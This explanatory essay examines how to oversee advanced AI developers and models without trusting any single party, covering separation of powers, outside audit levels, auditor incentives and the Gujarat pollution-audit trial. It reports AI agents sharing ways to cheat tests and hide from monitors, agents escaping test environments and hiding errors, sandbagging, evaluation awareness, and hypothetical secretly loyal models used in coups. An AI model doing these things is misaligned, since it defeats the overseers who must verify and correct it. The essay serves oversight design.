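# Oversight of advanced AI without a single trusted party

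## Why no single party is to be trusted, and what that requires

Oversight of advanced AI means checking the companies that build the most capable AI models, and the models themselves, with some power to correct the problems found. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who holds them can run or alter the model. The developer is the company or public body that trains a model and controls its weights. An overseer is any person, body or AI system that checks a developer or an AI system. Most oversight in 2026 depends at some point on the developer's cooperation. The alternative is to arrange oversight so that the outcome doesn't depend on any one party's honesty. The oldest thinking about how to do this comes from constitutional theory.

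### Whose word the public takes

In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was rolling out GPT-6 Astra. An outsider who wanted to know whether the release was safe had to start with the company. OpenAI published a safety overview that described stricter isolation of the model during development, encryption of its saved copies, monitoring of everything it did, and an evaluation it had to pass before staff could use it. Outsiders cannot inspect these measures. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes long risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August one moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

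Outside evaluators help, within limits. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating AI research. The review drew on material Anthropic had not made public, so readers have to trust METR's judgment of that material and trust that Anthropic handed over the documents that mattered. Developers also choose which evaluators get access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the two companies would not give their new models to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. In December the institute published test results for GPT-6 Astra and a later version, so any refusal by OpenAI did not last.

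A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. OpenAI listed this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of its alignment results in Astra's system card (the technical report that accompanies a release). It also reported that Astra had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer can learn less about misbehaviour from the reasoning the model writes out as it works. Better tests can partly make up for this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated work as a research assistant inside an AI lab and made some of the scenarios hard for models to tell from real use. The models they tested dated from 2025, and newer ones may be better at telling the difference.

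The government's word should not be taken on trust either. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, had reported that month that many details of the process were confidential. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the framework a de facto licensing system, but could not establish which models it covered or who had access to the text. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argued that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

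### Dividing power and checking it

Eighteenth-century constitutional writers wanted a government strong enough to act, but they could not assume that the people in it would be good. In *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, a book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argued from experience that anyone with power tends to abuse it and to push it as far as possible. He wrote that "virtue itself has need of limits" and that the remedy is to use power to check power. He distinguished the powers to make laws, carry them out and judge cases. A body that both makes and carries out the laws can write a tyrannical law knowing that it will also apply it.

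Separation of powers gives different functions to different bodies so that none holds them all. Vile (1998), in *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, describes a "pure" version in which three branches keep strictly to their own functions and share no members. He finds that this version has no way to restrain a branch that oversteps, because any other branch that intervened would be leaving its own function. Constitution-makers addressed this problem with checks and balances, which are powers that let one body block or correct another, such as an executive's power to veto laws or a legislature's power to impeach officials. Because these powers are limited, the basic division of functions remains.

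Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, adds that both ideas differ from spreading power among many bodies. Ten regional agencies that each wrote rules, judged cases and enforced the judgments would spread power widely without separating those three functions. Waldron argues for separation partly because officials should lay down a general rule before anyone decides whether a particular person has broken it.

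James Madison argued in *The Federalist 51* (1788), written to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution, that maintaining such a division in practice requires each department to have "a will of its own". Its members should depend as little as possible on the other departments for their appointment or pay; judges who depend on the legislature for their salaries are independent in name only. Members also need the legal means to resist the other departments and a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote, because rival interests can make up for the lack of better motives. He doubted that an absolute veto alone would be enough, because a weak department might not dare to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

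Montesquieu wrote that Venice had separate bodies to make laws, execute them and judge cases, but that these amounted to almost one power because their magistrates all came from the same nobility. He also thought the Roman tribunes' power to halt executive action, as well as legislation, did great harm, because executive business often has to be done quickly.

### Seeing, deciding and stopping

In AI, it is worth separating the jobs of seeing the evidence, making decisions, and carrying out those decisions or stopping them. The evidence includes test results, training records, incident logs and the model itself. The decisions are whether to train a model, release it or keep running it. Whoever controls the weights and the computers carries out a decision or stops it. When Astra came out, OpenAI held the logs, made the decision and ran the servers.

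Giving one of these functions to another party achieves little unless that party can also stop or delay the others. An evaluator with full access but no say in the decision can write a critical report, and the release can still go ahead. A regulator may have the legal right to refuse a release, but if its only evidence is the developer's summary, the developer has largely made the decision already. A refusal is only advice unless the party refusing has some power over the weights, the computers, or the people who control them. Waldron's point about order also applies here, because a developer that writes its release criteria after seeing the results can fit them to the model it already has.

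*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) extends the constitutional analogy by counting certain AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, each meant to check the others. This describes what the systems do, without claiming that they are persons. Oversight requires only the narrower point that an AI system's behaviour can defeat a check, so its own output cannot be the only evidence about it.

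### Four failures

The most obvious failure is a developer concealing an incident. In 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps). For about two months, the agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, as a message board to share tips on cheating on the tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

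OpenAI argued that the episode resembled misalignment it had already disclosed and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. Its full statement appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The defence has some merit, since OpenAI says it went public within a day when its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But under this reasoning, the developer decides which incidents are alike. US law did not require disclosure, and the European Commission received a report on the wiki but would not say when.

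Developers can also cut corners in ways that their own staff notice. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, months before agents escaped their test environments. According to the article, executives ignored them and wanted the tests to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who saw a dangerously widening gap between AI's power and human control. The public learned about the ignored warnings and these sources' concerns from journalists.

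A second failure can occur even when the company is honest, because the AI system itself misleads. The agents on DseWiki also traded ways of hiding their behaviour from human monitors, and when the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a route to a backup page. Outsiders could at least read these posts, because the wiki was public. The Irish Times' *'You do not answer to corporations or governments'* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents later in September, including AI systems that hid errors. A developer can then give others false information in good faith, because the system has distorted the records the developer relies on.

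A dishonest developer can deliberately make its model dishonest too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) develops the idea of a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into an AI system to serve one person or group. Ordinarily, an honest developer can investigate a misleading model, and an honest model might expose a dishonest developer's conduct. With a secret loyalty, the executive who would order the investigation planted the loyalty, and the model hides it for that executive.

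In their account, the head of an AI company first replaces staff with AI systems that obey him. He orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation builds the one after. Eventually an army buys systems from this line. Its inspectors test them at purchase, long after the loyalty was built in, and the systems can try hard to pass. The company head could also tell a model to underperform on evaluations so that outsiders underestimate its abilities.

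This is a forecast. In April 2025 the authors judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that planting a loyalty in a prominent model would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. They expected the risk of being noticed by colleagues to fall as AI systems took over the work. They left open whether detection would keep pace. Researchers have begun planting hidden objectives to test whether auditors can find them.

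Overseers can also fail, because they may depend on the company they review. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, and set the terms of their review. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The reviewers had a few days on site. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access and have to weigh how hard they can press. This is evidence of the dependence Madison warned about, but it doesn't prove that anyone softened a finding.

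Governments can fail in a worse way, by turning their power on the public. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson pointed to Venezuela, which had been a healthy democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020, after its leaders packed the courts and legislature with loyalists. Leaders with the same aim would have reason to capture an overseer that could block AI models, so the design should also limit how governments use AI.

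### Why AI could concentrate power

Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" gives three risk factors for a coup assisted by advanced AI, one of which is an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leader. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order, and AI systems that replace them could remove that check. Leaders have an interest in making these systems obedient. It is also hard to specify how else the systems should behave, because law, instructions and ethics conflict, and it is unclear what a system should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal. In a war or an emergency, fewer people would look closely at whom the systems are loyal to.

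An AI system could also be secretly loyal to a leader, even where public scrutiny rules out open loyalty. Automating AI research makes a secret loyalty easier to plant because fewer people are involved in development who could notice it. Auditors may be unable to find it if their own AI tools are weaker than the developer's, or if they lack access to the model's internals and training data.

The third factor is exclusive access to capabilities such as weapons design, hacking and strategic planning. Rising costs, a government decision to merge developers, or a runaway lead for the first company to automate its research could reduce the number of leading developers. Inside each company, security rules may keep the strongest models from ordinary staff while the chief executive insists on full access. The factors reinforce one another, since a leader with the only copy of a powerful research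 model is well placed to plant loyalties that nobody else can detect.

"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that militaries buy AI systems from several suppliers. That could still leave a country exposed. Davidson, who co-wrote the paper, argued on AXRP that a coup succeeds when everyone expects it to succeed, so it might be enough for a tenth of the military systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the other nine-tenths do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects a country only if some of their systems would resist a coup.

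### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the difficulty behind all of these cases a principal-agent problem. It arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and knows more about the work. For example, a homeowner who hires a builder cannot see inside the finished walls. The homeowner can give the builder a reason to do the job well, for instance by holding back part of the payment, or can pay an inspector. But the inspector is also an agent, and may get most of his work through builders.

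AI oversight is a chain in which each party relies on the next. Voters rely on legislators, legislators on a regulator, the regulator on auditors and on the developer, and the developer on its model. Every new overseer adds a link that can fail. The last link is unusual because the developer shapes the model's dispositions, through training that voters cannot observe.

### What still has to be trusted

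No arrangement gets rid of trust. Even with checks and balances, Madison considered dependence on the people the primary control on government and called the other controls "auxiliary precautions". Every safeguard has a trust assumption, meaning something that must be true for it to work. When a company reports on its own safety, the public has to assume that it is honest and competent. With an outside auditor, the public has to assume instead that the auditor is honest and that the company has shown it the right records. If three auditors can each halt a release, only one of them needs to be honest and capable. A chip that signs a report of the code it is running shifts trust to the chip's designer and manufacturer.

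Suppose, for illustration, that each of three auditors has a one-in-ten chance of serving the developer, independently of the others. All three would then fail together one time in a thousand. If the developer also pays all three, and there is a one-in-twenty chance that this captures them as a group, the joint failure rate rises to about 5 per cent. Even ten auditors on the same payroll would barely reduce it. Venice's magistrates had the same weakness. Requiring all three auditors to approve a release also lets any one of them hold up a safe one.

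Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that every current approach rests on the AI provider's cooperation, which becomes less reliable as the threats get worse. He compares self-governance to a soccer team refereeing its own match. He proposes a layer outside the AI system that judges the system's actions while it runs and keeps its own decisions open to inspection. The diagnosis is sound, but the remedy shifts trust to whoever runs the layer and whoever makes sure that the provider sends all of the system's activity through it. Sawaf also holds that a framework that covers only some of the threats has failed outright. That seems too strict, since he grants that companies' internal safety work measurably reduces the more contained harms.

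### Trustworthy models first?

A rival view is that the priority should be making models and leaders trustworthy. In Astra's system card, OpenAI called alignment, which is training a model to behave as people intend, the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, and described monitoring as an additional layer. The case for this order is strong. A model with no tendency to deceive is safe when nobody is watching, and no institution can watch everything. Monitoring also takes significant computing power, as OpenAI reported for Astra. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could dismantle many of its proposed safeguards on the way to a coup, so leaders' character matters whatever the rules are.

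It is hard to know when alignment has succeeded. The system card that calls alignment the primary lever also reports evaluation awareness and a fall in monitorability, both of which make alignment harder to confirm. Until somebody can reliably distinguish an aligned model from one that only behaves well in tests, the decision to release has to rest partly on other grounds. Even if alignment succeeds, it matters whom the model is aligned with. Researchers at Forethought expect a risk of coups whether or not alignment works, since a perfectly obedient system could obey one person. There is also no test for whether a leader is incorruptible, and companies and countries change leaders.

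Alignment work is still worth doing, because a better-behaved model gives overseers fewer problems to catch. But oversight cannot wait until alignment is solved. Developers are releasing models now, and Forethought's researchers want safeguards in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully assist a coup, whether or not anyone can verify a model's loyalties by then.

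## Outside audits and the independence of auditors

Outside audits are the most developed proposal for getting evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the developer. The auditor gets access to non-public information and uses it to verify the developer's claims and practices. Accountants have long audited company finances, and both their methods and their failures have shaped the plans for AI. An audit is of little use if the auditor sees only what the developer chooses to show, or has reasons to keep quiet about the findings.

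### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed grading audits by how much confidence they justify. Their AI Assurance Levels run from a few weeks of testing (AAL-1) to continuous verification (AAL-4), which they call "treaty-grade" because rival countries might rely on it. At the higher levels the auditor examines the whole company, because harm can also come from models it uses only internally or from stolen model weights.

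| Level | Length | Typical access | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training data and logs; incident records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
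| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor runs private tests on one AI system and reads what the company provides. This can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in safeguards, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. The auditor will miss abilities that take skill to draw out, models the company hasn't mentioned, and any deliberate concealment. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds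 of cyberattack.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, compares written policy with what staff say happens, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. This work can uncover negligence and cherry-picked results. But the auditor has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Hidden training runs, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud can all go undetected.

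Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Both levels assume that the company is honest but makes mistakes. An AAL-2 auditor at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 would have received incident records that OpenAI itself had compiled. The auditor would have learned about the agents on the German wiki only if OpenAI had listed the episode, or if it had come up in a sampled log or an interview.

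AAL-3 is the first level designed to catch most concealment. The auditor tracks where the company's computing power goes, so that a large undisclosed training run leaves a gap in the accounts. The audit still assumes that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one of the several auditors is honest and competent. Collusion among several parties or tampered chips could defeat it.

One honest auditor is enough only if that auditor can see the relevant evidence and report it. At AAL-3, a lead auditor may subcontract specialised work. Finding a discrepancy in the computing records offers no protection if the subcontractor can report it only to a dishonest lead auditor. The proposal includes an oversight body that receives unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Each subcontractor would also need a way to report directly to that body.

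At AAL-4, several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies each get full access to the organisation. They use attestation, in which hardware signs a report of the code it is running, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Staff can earn bounties for disclosing hidden computing power. Even this level cannot rule out unforeseen evasion techniques or unknown flaws in the cryptography.

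These are design goals for the upper levels, since nobody had carried out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit when the proposal appeared. The paper called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible then, and its timeline depended on investment starting soon. Some of its authors also work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would gain from more demand for audits.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to outside audits. A $5 million annual audit would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year. Skilled people are scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of advanced AI. Many experts in the field own shares in the companies they would audit.

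The proposed independence rules also get stricter with each level. AAL-1 requires the usual disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and limits how much an auditor can earn from one client. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. The company may therefore pay its own auditor at AAL-1 and AAL-2, where the auditor relies most on what the company tells it.

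### Why auditors drift towards their clients

A company that chooses its auditor can choose a different one next year, so even without a bribe, an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt on close calls, such as whether a failed test was a fluke or whether a missing record matters. A reputation for leniency also helps auditors attract other clients. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

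Working for free does not remove the pressure in AI, because evaluators also depend on the developer for access to its next model.

The best-known case of a company's chosen auditor failing is that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) uses the case to show that auditors stake their reputations on their work and can lose them over a single fraud. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's books. Andersen also sold Enron consulting services, so it had more than an audit fee at stake.

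A simple calculation shows how strong the deterrent has to be. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year, about the price of an AAL-2 audit, and would replace the auditor after an honest but damaging report. If the auditor could otherwise expect three more years of work, honesty costs it $3 million, ignoring the fact that later income is worth less than income now. For honesty to pay, the expected penalty for a false report must be more than $3 million. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught:

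fine × chance of detection > $3 million

To deter false reports, a fine has to exceed $30 million if the regulator catches 10 per cent of them, but only $6 million if it catches 50 per cent. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not pay $30 million, and a fine it cannot pay adds no deterrence. Catching more false reports is therefore more promising than raising the fine.

An auditor may fear losing its licence more than a fine, but the strength of that threat depends on how many clients it has. Suppose each client is worth $3 million, an honest report loses the auditor one client, and being caught lying loses it all of them. With ten clients, an honest auditor keeps $27 million. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, a dishonest auditor has a 90 per cent chance of keeping $30 million, which also averages $27 million. Honesty is more profitable only when the number of clients is greater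 than one divided by the chance of detection. With four clients, the auditor would need to expect a regulator to catch more than a quarter of false reports for honesty to be more profitable. Since few companies build the most advanced models, the threat is weaker for a specialist AI auditor than for a large accounting firm.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing these incentives changes what auditors report comes from pollution control. In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator certified auditors and could strike them off for false reports, and no auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories still chose and paid their auditors.

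By the time Duflo and colleagues studied the scheme, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

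The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years, 2009 and 2010. About half continued under the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. They called these visits back-checks.
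- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The less accurate half earned 35,000 or 40,000 rupees per audit and the more accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59 per cent of the same factories exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, low enough for a factory to appear legal but not so low as to raise suspicion.

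The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new rules, so the drop did not come simply from the reform attracting more honest auditors.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because factories responded to accurate reports mainly when the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

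The reform did not end false reporting. Auditors under the new rules still put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks. About three in ten factories under either system filed no report in a given year, and under the old system the dirtiest factories seem to have been especially likely not to file. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they could not separate their effects, although auditors reported more honestly still when the accuracy bonus began. The researchers also warned that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300.

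The lesson for AI is that certification, a ban on repeat work beyond three years and the threat of disqualification all failed while the factory chose the auditor and nobody checked the results. The size of the improvement is a much weaker guide, because a second team can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment a few days later, and few AI measurements can be checked that way. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which a smokestack cannot do.

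The markets for auditors also differ. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, all certified for the same one-day visits. An AI audit can take months, and the evaluators specialise. Apollo Research works mainly on deception, and SecureBio on biological risks. An official drawing names at random would often have only one or two qualified candidates.

### When the auditor and the company collude

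The market already rewarded the Gujarat auditors for leniency, so they needed no secret deal. An auditor and a company can also cooperate deliberately. Tirole (1986) modelled this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* by adding a supervisor to the principal-agent problem. The supervisor reports on evidence of the agent's effort that the principal cannot see. All three observe an outcome that depends on both effort and luck.

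If the principal can see every payment, it can solve the problem cheaply by paying the supervisor a fixed salary, whatever the report contains. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, and the principal can safely base the agent's pay on the report.

This solution fails if the agent can reward the supervisor secretly. Once the agent's pay depends on the report, a favourable report is worth money to the agent, who can share the gain with the supervisor. In a 1985 working paper, Tirole gives the example of an engineer who checks a sample of a worker's products for faults. If the owner can see that the products have arrived but not whether they are any good, the engineer and the worker will agree to report few faults, and no payment scheme will make them report truthfully. The owner would then do better not to hire the engineer. The owner does better if a later result reveals the products'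 quality, because the engineer's pay can depend on that result.

In an AI audit, the public or a regulator is the principal, the developer is the agent and the auditor is the supervisor. Suppose a damaging report would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million. A regulator might offer the auditor a $2 million bonus for proving a serious violation, but the developer could afford to offer far more for silence. Tirole expected most hidden rewards to take forms other than money. A developer could offer a consulting contract, a future job or early access to its next model. Such favours usually cost the giver more than they are worth to the recipient. If the auditor received only a tenth of the value the developer spent, the regulator could outbid the developer with a bonus above $5 million. Consulting bans and waiting periods before job moves help by making favours harder to deliver.

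*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to a supervisor who accepts a reward to stop looking. This is harder to prove than a false report, because the auditor never has to write anything untrue. An auditor of an AI company could, for example, agree to a scope that excludes the company's internal models and then describe the rest accurately.

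Tirole argues that long relationships make collusion easier because each side can return favours over time. This helps explain why organisations bring in outside consultants and why governments move civil servants between posts. However, AAL-3 requires a lead auditor who stays for years, since understanding a large AI company takes time. Duflo and her co-authors likewise suggested longer assignments where learning a client's business is expensive. One compromise would be to keep the lead auditor and regularly replace the people who check the lead auditor's work.

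### Who monitors the monitor?

If another overseer is hired to check the auditor, that overseer needs checking too. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that gives the monitor a reason to do the work even when nobody else can see what the monitor observes. The principal secretly arranges a violation from time to time and rewards the monitor for reporting it. Because the violations are arranged in secret, the monitor has to look to know when there is one to report.

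Suppose a careful search costs an auditor $200,000 and always finds a planted violation. If the regulator plants a violation in one of every ten audits, the reward must be more than $2 million, because the auditor will collect it only one time in ten. If the regulator plants one in every two audits, the reward only has to be more than $400,000. The regulator can therefore offer smaller rewards only by planting more violations. Rahman accepts this trade-off. His contract relies on what he calls virtual enforcement, which gets very close to the desired behaviour without quite reaching it.

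The regulator also has to stop an auditor from claiming a violation every time. It could charge the auditor for false alarms, but a report that does not match a planted violation may have uncovered a real one, so somebody has to investigate before the regulator imposes a charge.

In an AI audit, the planted violation could be an altered test result, a missing incident record or a model with a hidden objective. Planting one inside a working company is harder than in a research experiment. The person who plants it needs access to the developer's systems, but the managers who deal with the auditor must not find out, because they could tell the auditor. If the regulator uses an employee of the developer, that employee must also be trusted. The false record must look real without misleading the company's own safety staff, so somebody has to keep track of it and remove it afterwards.

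AI audits are also infrequent. If an auditor does one audit a year, and each has a 10 per cent chance of containing a planted violation, the auditor would be tested about once every ten years. Planting many small violations in each audit would test the auditor more often.

The back-checks in Gujarat also tested auditors, but without planted violations. Duflo and colleagues noted that pollution varies somewhat at random, so an auditor who invented a reading was unlikely to match the second measurement. A second team that reran a random sample of an AI auditor's tests could catch invented results in the same way. It could not catch anything the developer had hidden from both teams. Planted violations are also limited, because they test only whether the auditor finds what the regulator knew to plant.

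### Changing who chooses and who pays

Pooled funding ends the direct payment from the company to its auditor. An industry levy could fund the pool. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could pay for audits. They think insurers are promising because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has less reason to care about a catastrophe that costs far more. Some insurers have also asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks.

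If the company still picks the auditor, a lenient auditor would win more work even if the fee came from pooled money, so selection probably matters more than payment. The company could pay a fixed fee to an auditor chosen by an outside body, with no right to dismiss that auditor. The auditor would then lose no future work by reporting honestly, which removes the $3 million loss in the example above. This would also make a levy unnecessary. The company could still offer hidden favours, so the rules on jobs and consulting would remain necessary.

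There is a precedent for taking the choice of auditor away from the company. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator reformed its system in 2015, after the trial, and now requires auditors to be assigned at random.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pool fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. The fee system would be opt-in, so a developer with something to hide could stay out, much as some of Gujarat's factories filed no reports. The proposal warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight could also come under political pressure, and an official who controls the assignments can send a friendly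 auditor to a favoured company or a hostile one to its rival.

Assignment could also be weighted by speciality, so that a biosecurity question went to one of the few groups able to answer it. But with so few groups, developers would soon learn which auditors to expect and could build relationships with them in advance.

Accreditation mainly addresses competence. A public body sets minimum standards and can remove an auditor who falls below them. According to Transparency Coalition, California passed two measures in 2026, one to develop standards for AI auditors and the other to create a state register and ban unregistered auditing. Virginia ordered a study of licensing. Before the trial, Gujarat already certified auditors and could disqualify them, but this did little while nobody checked their readings.

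Revenue limits are common in other audit markets, where earning more than 10 or 15 per cent of fees from one client can count as a threat to independence. To stay under 15 per cent, an auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic for firms that audit only the most advanced developers, and suggest that the limit may have to be higher. Firms could also spread their income by auditing smaller AI companies.

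### An auditor of auditors

After Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This nonprofit body decides who may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that would set standards, inspect audits and revoke credentials. It would be a nonprofit so that it could pay more than the government does and compete with AI companies for staff. The government would give final approval to its standards.

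Such a board raises the chance that somebody will catch a false report, which was the more promising option in the calculation about fines. The Gujarat trial gives some support for this. Near the end of the study, auditors whose work had recently been back-checked began reporting more accurately even at factories under the old system, apparently because they realised that somebody might check those readings too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Their back-checkers also took new measurements, whereas an inspector who only reviews an auditor's paperwork may not notice that a test never took place.

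The American board left companies free to choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator had testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. According to Brundage and his co-authors, auditors were still rubber-stamping accounts before the 2008 financial crisis, six years after the Act. This suggests that an oversight board cannot fully make up for a client's power to replace its auditor, although inspections may still have helped, since auditing might have been worse without them.

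Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings is a smaller measure with some direct evidence behind it. Research on financial audits, which the same paper cites, found that results improved when lead auditors had to sign. A signature makes one person answerable for the conclusion, which is useful in AI audits because several specialist firms may share the work.

An AI oversight board would also need watching. Companies could lobby it, and its inspectors might hope for jobs with the auditors they inspect. The board could publish its inspection results and have a second body repeat a sample of its inspections, but the public would still have to rely on a court, a legislature or the press to notice if the board stopped doing its job.

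### What the law requires so far

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year.

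The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that the developer "shall annually retain a third party" to carry out the audit, so the developer selects the auditor. The developer may also pay the auditor, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the fee evidently doesn't count as one. The audit provisions don't limit how many years an auditor may stay or how much of its income may come from one developer, and they let the developer replace an auditor whose report it disliked. The ban on payment by results prevents the crudest form of influence, but the prospect of next year's fee could still influence the auditor.

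The Act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

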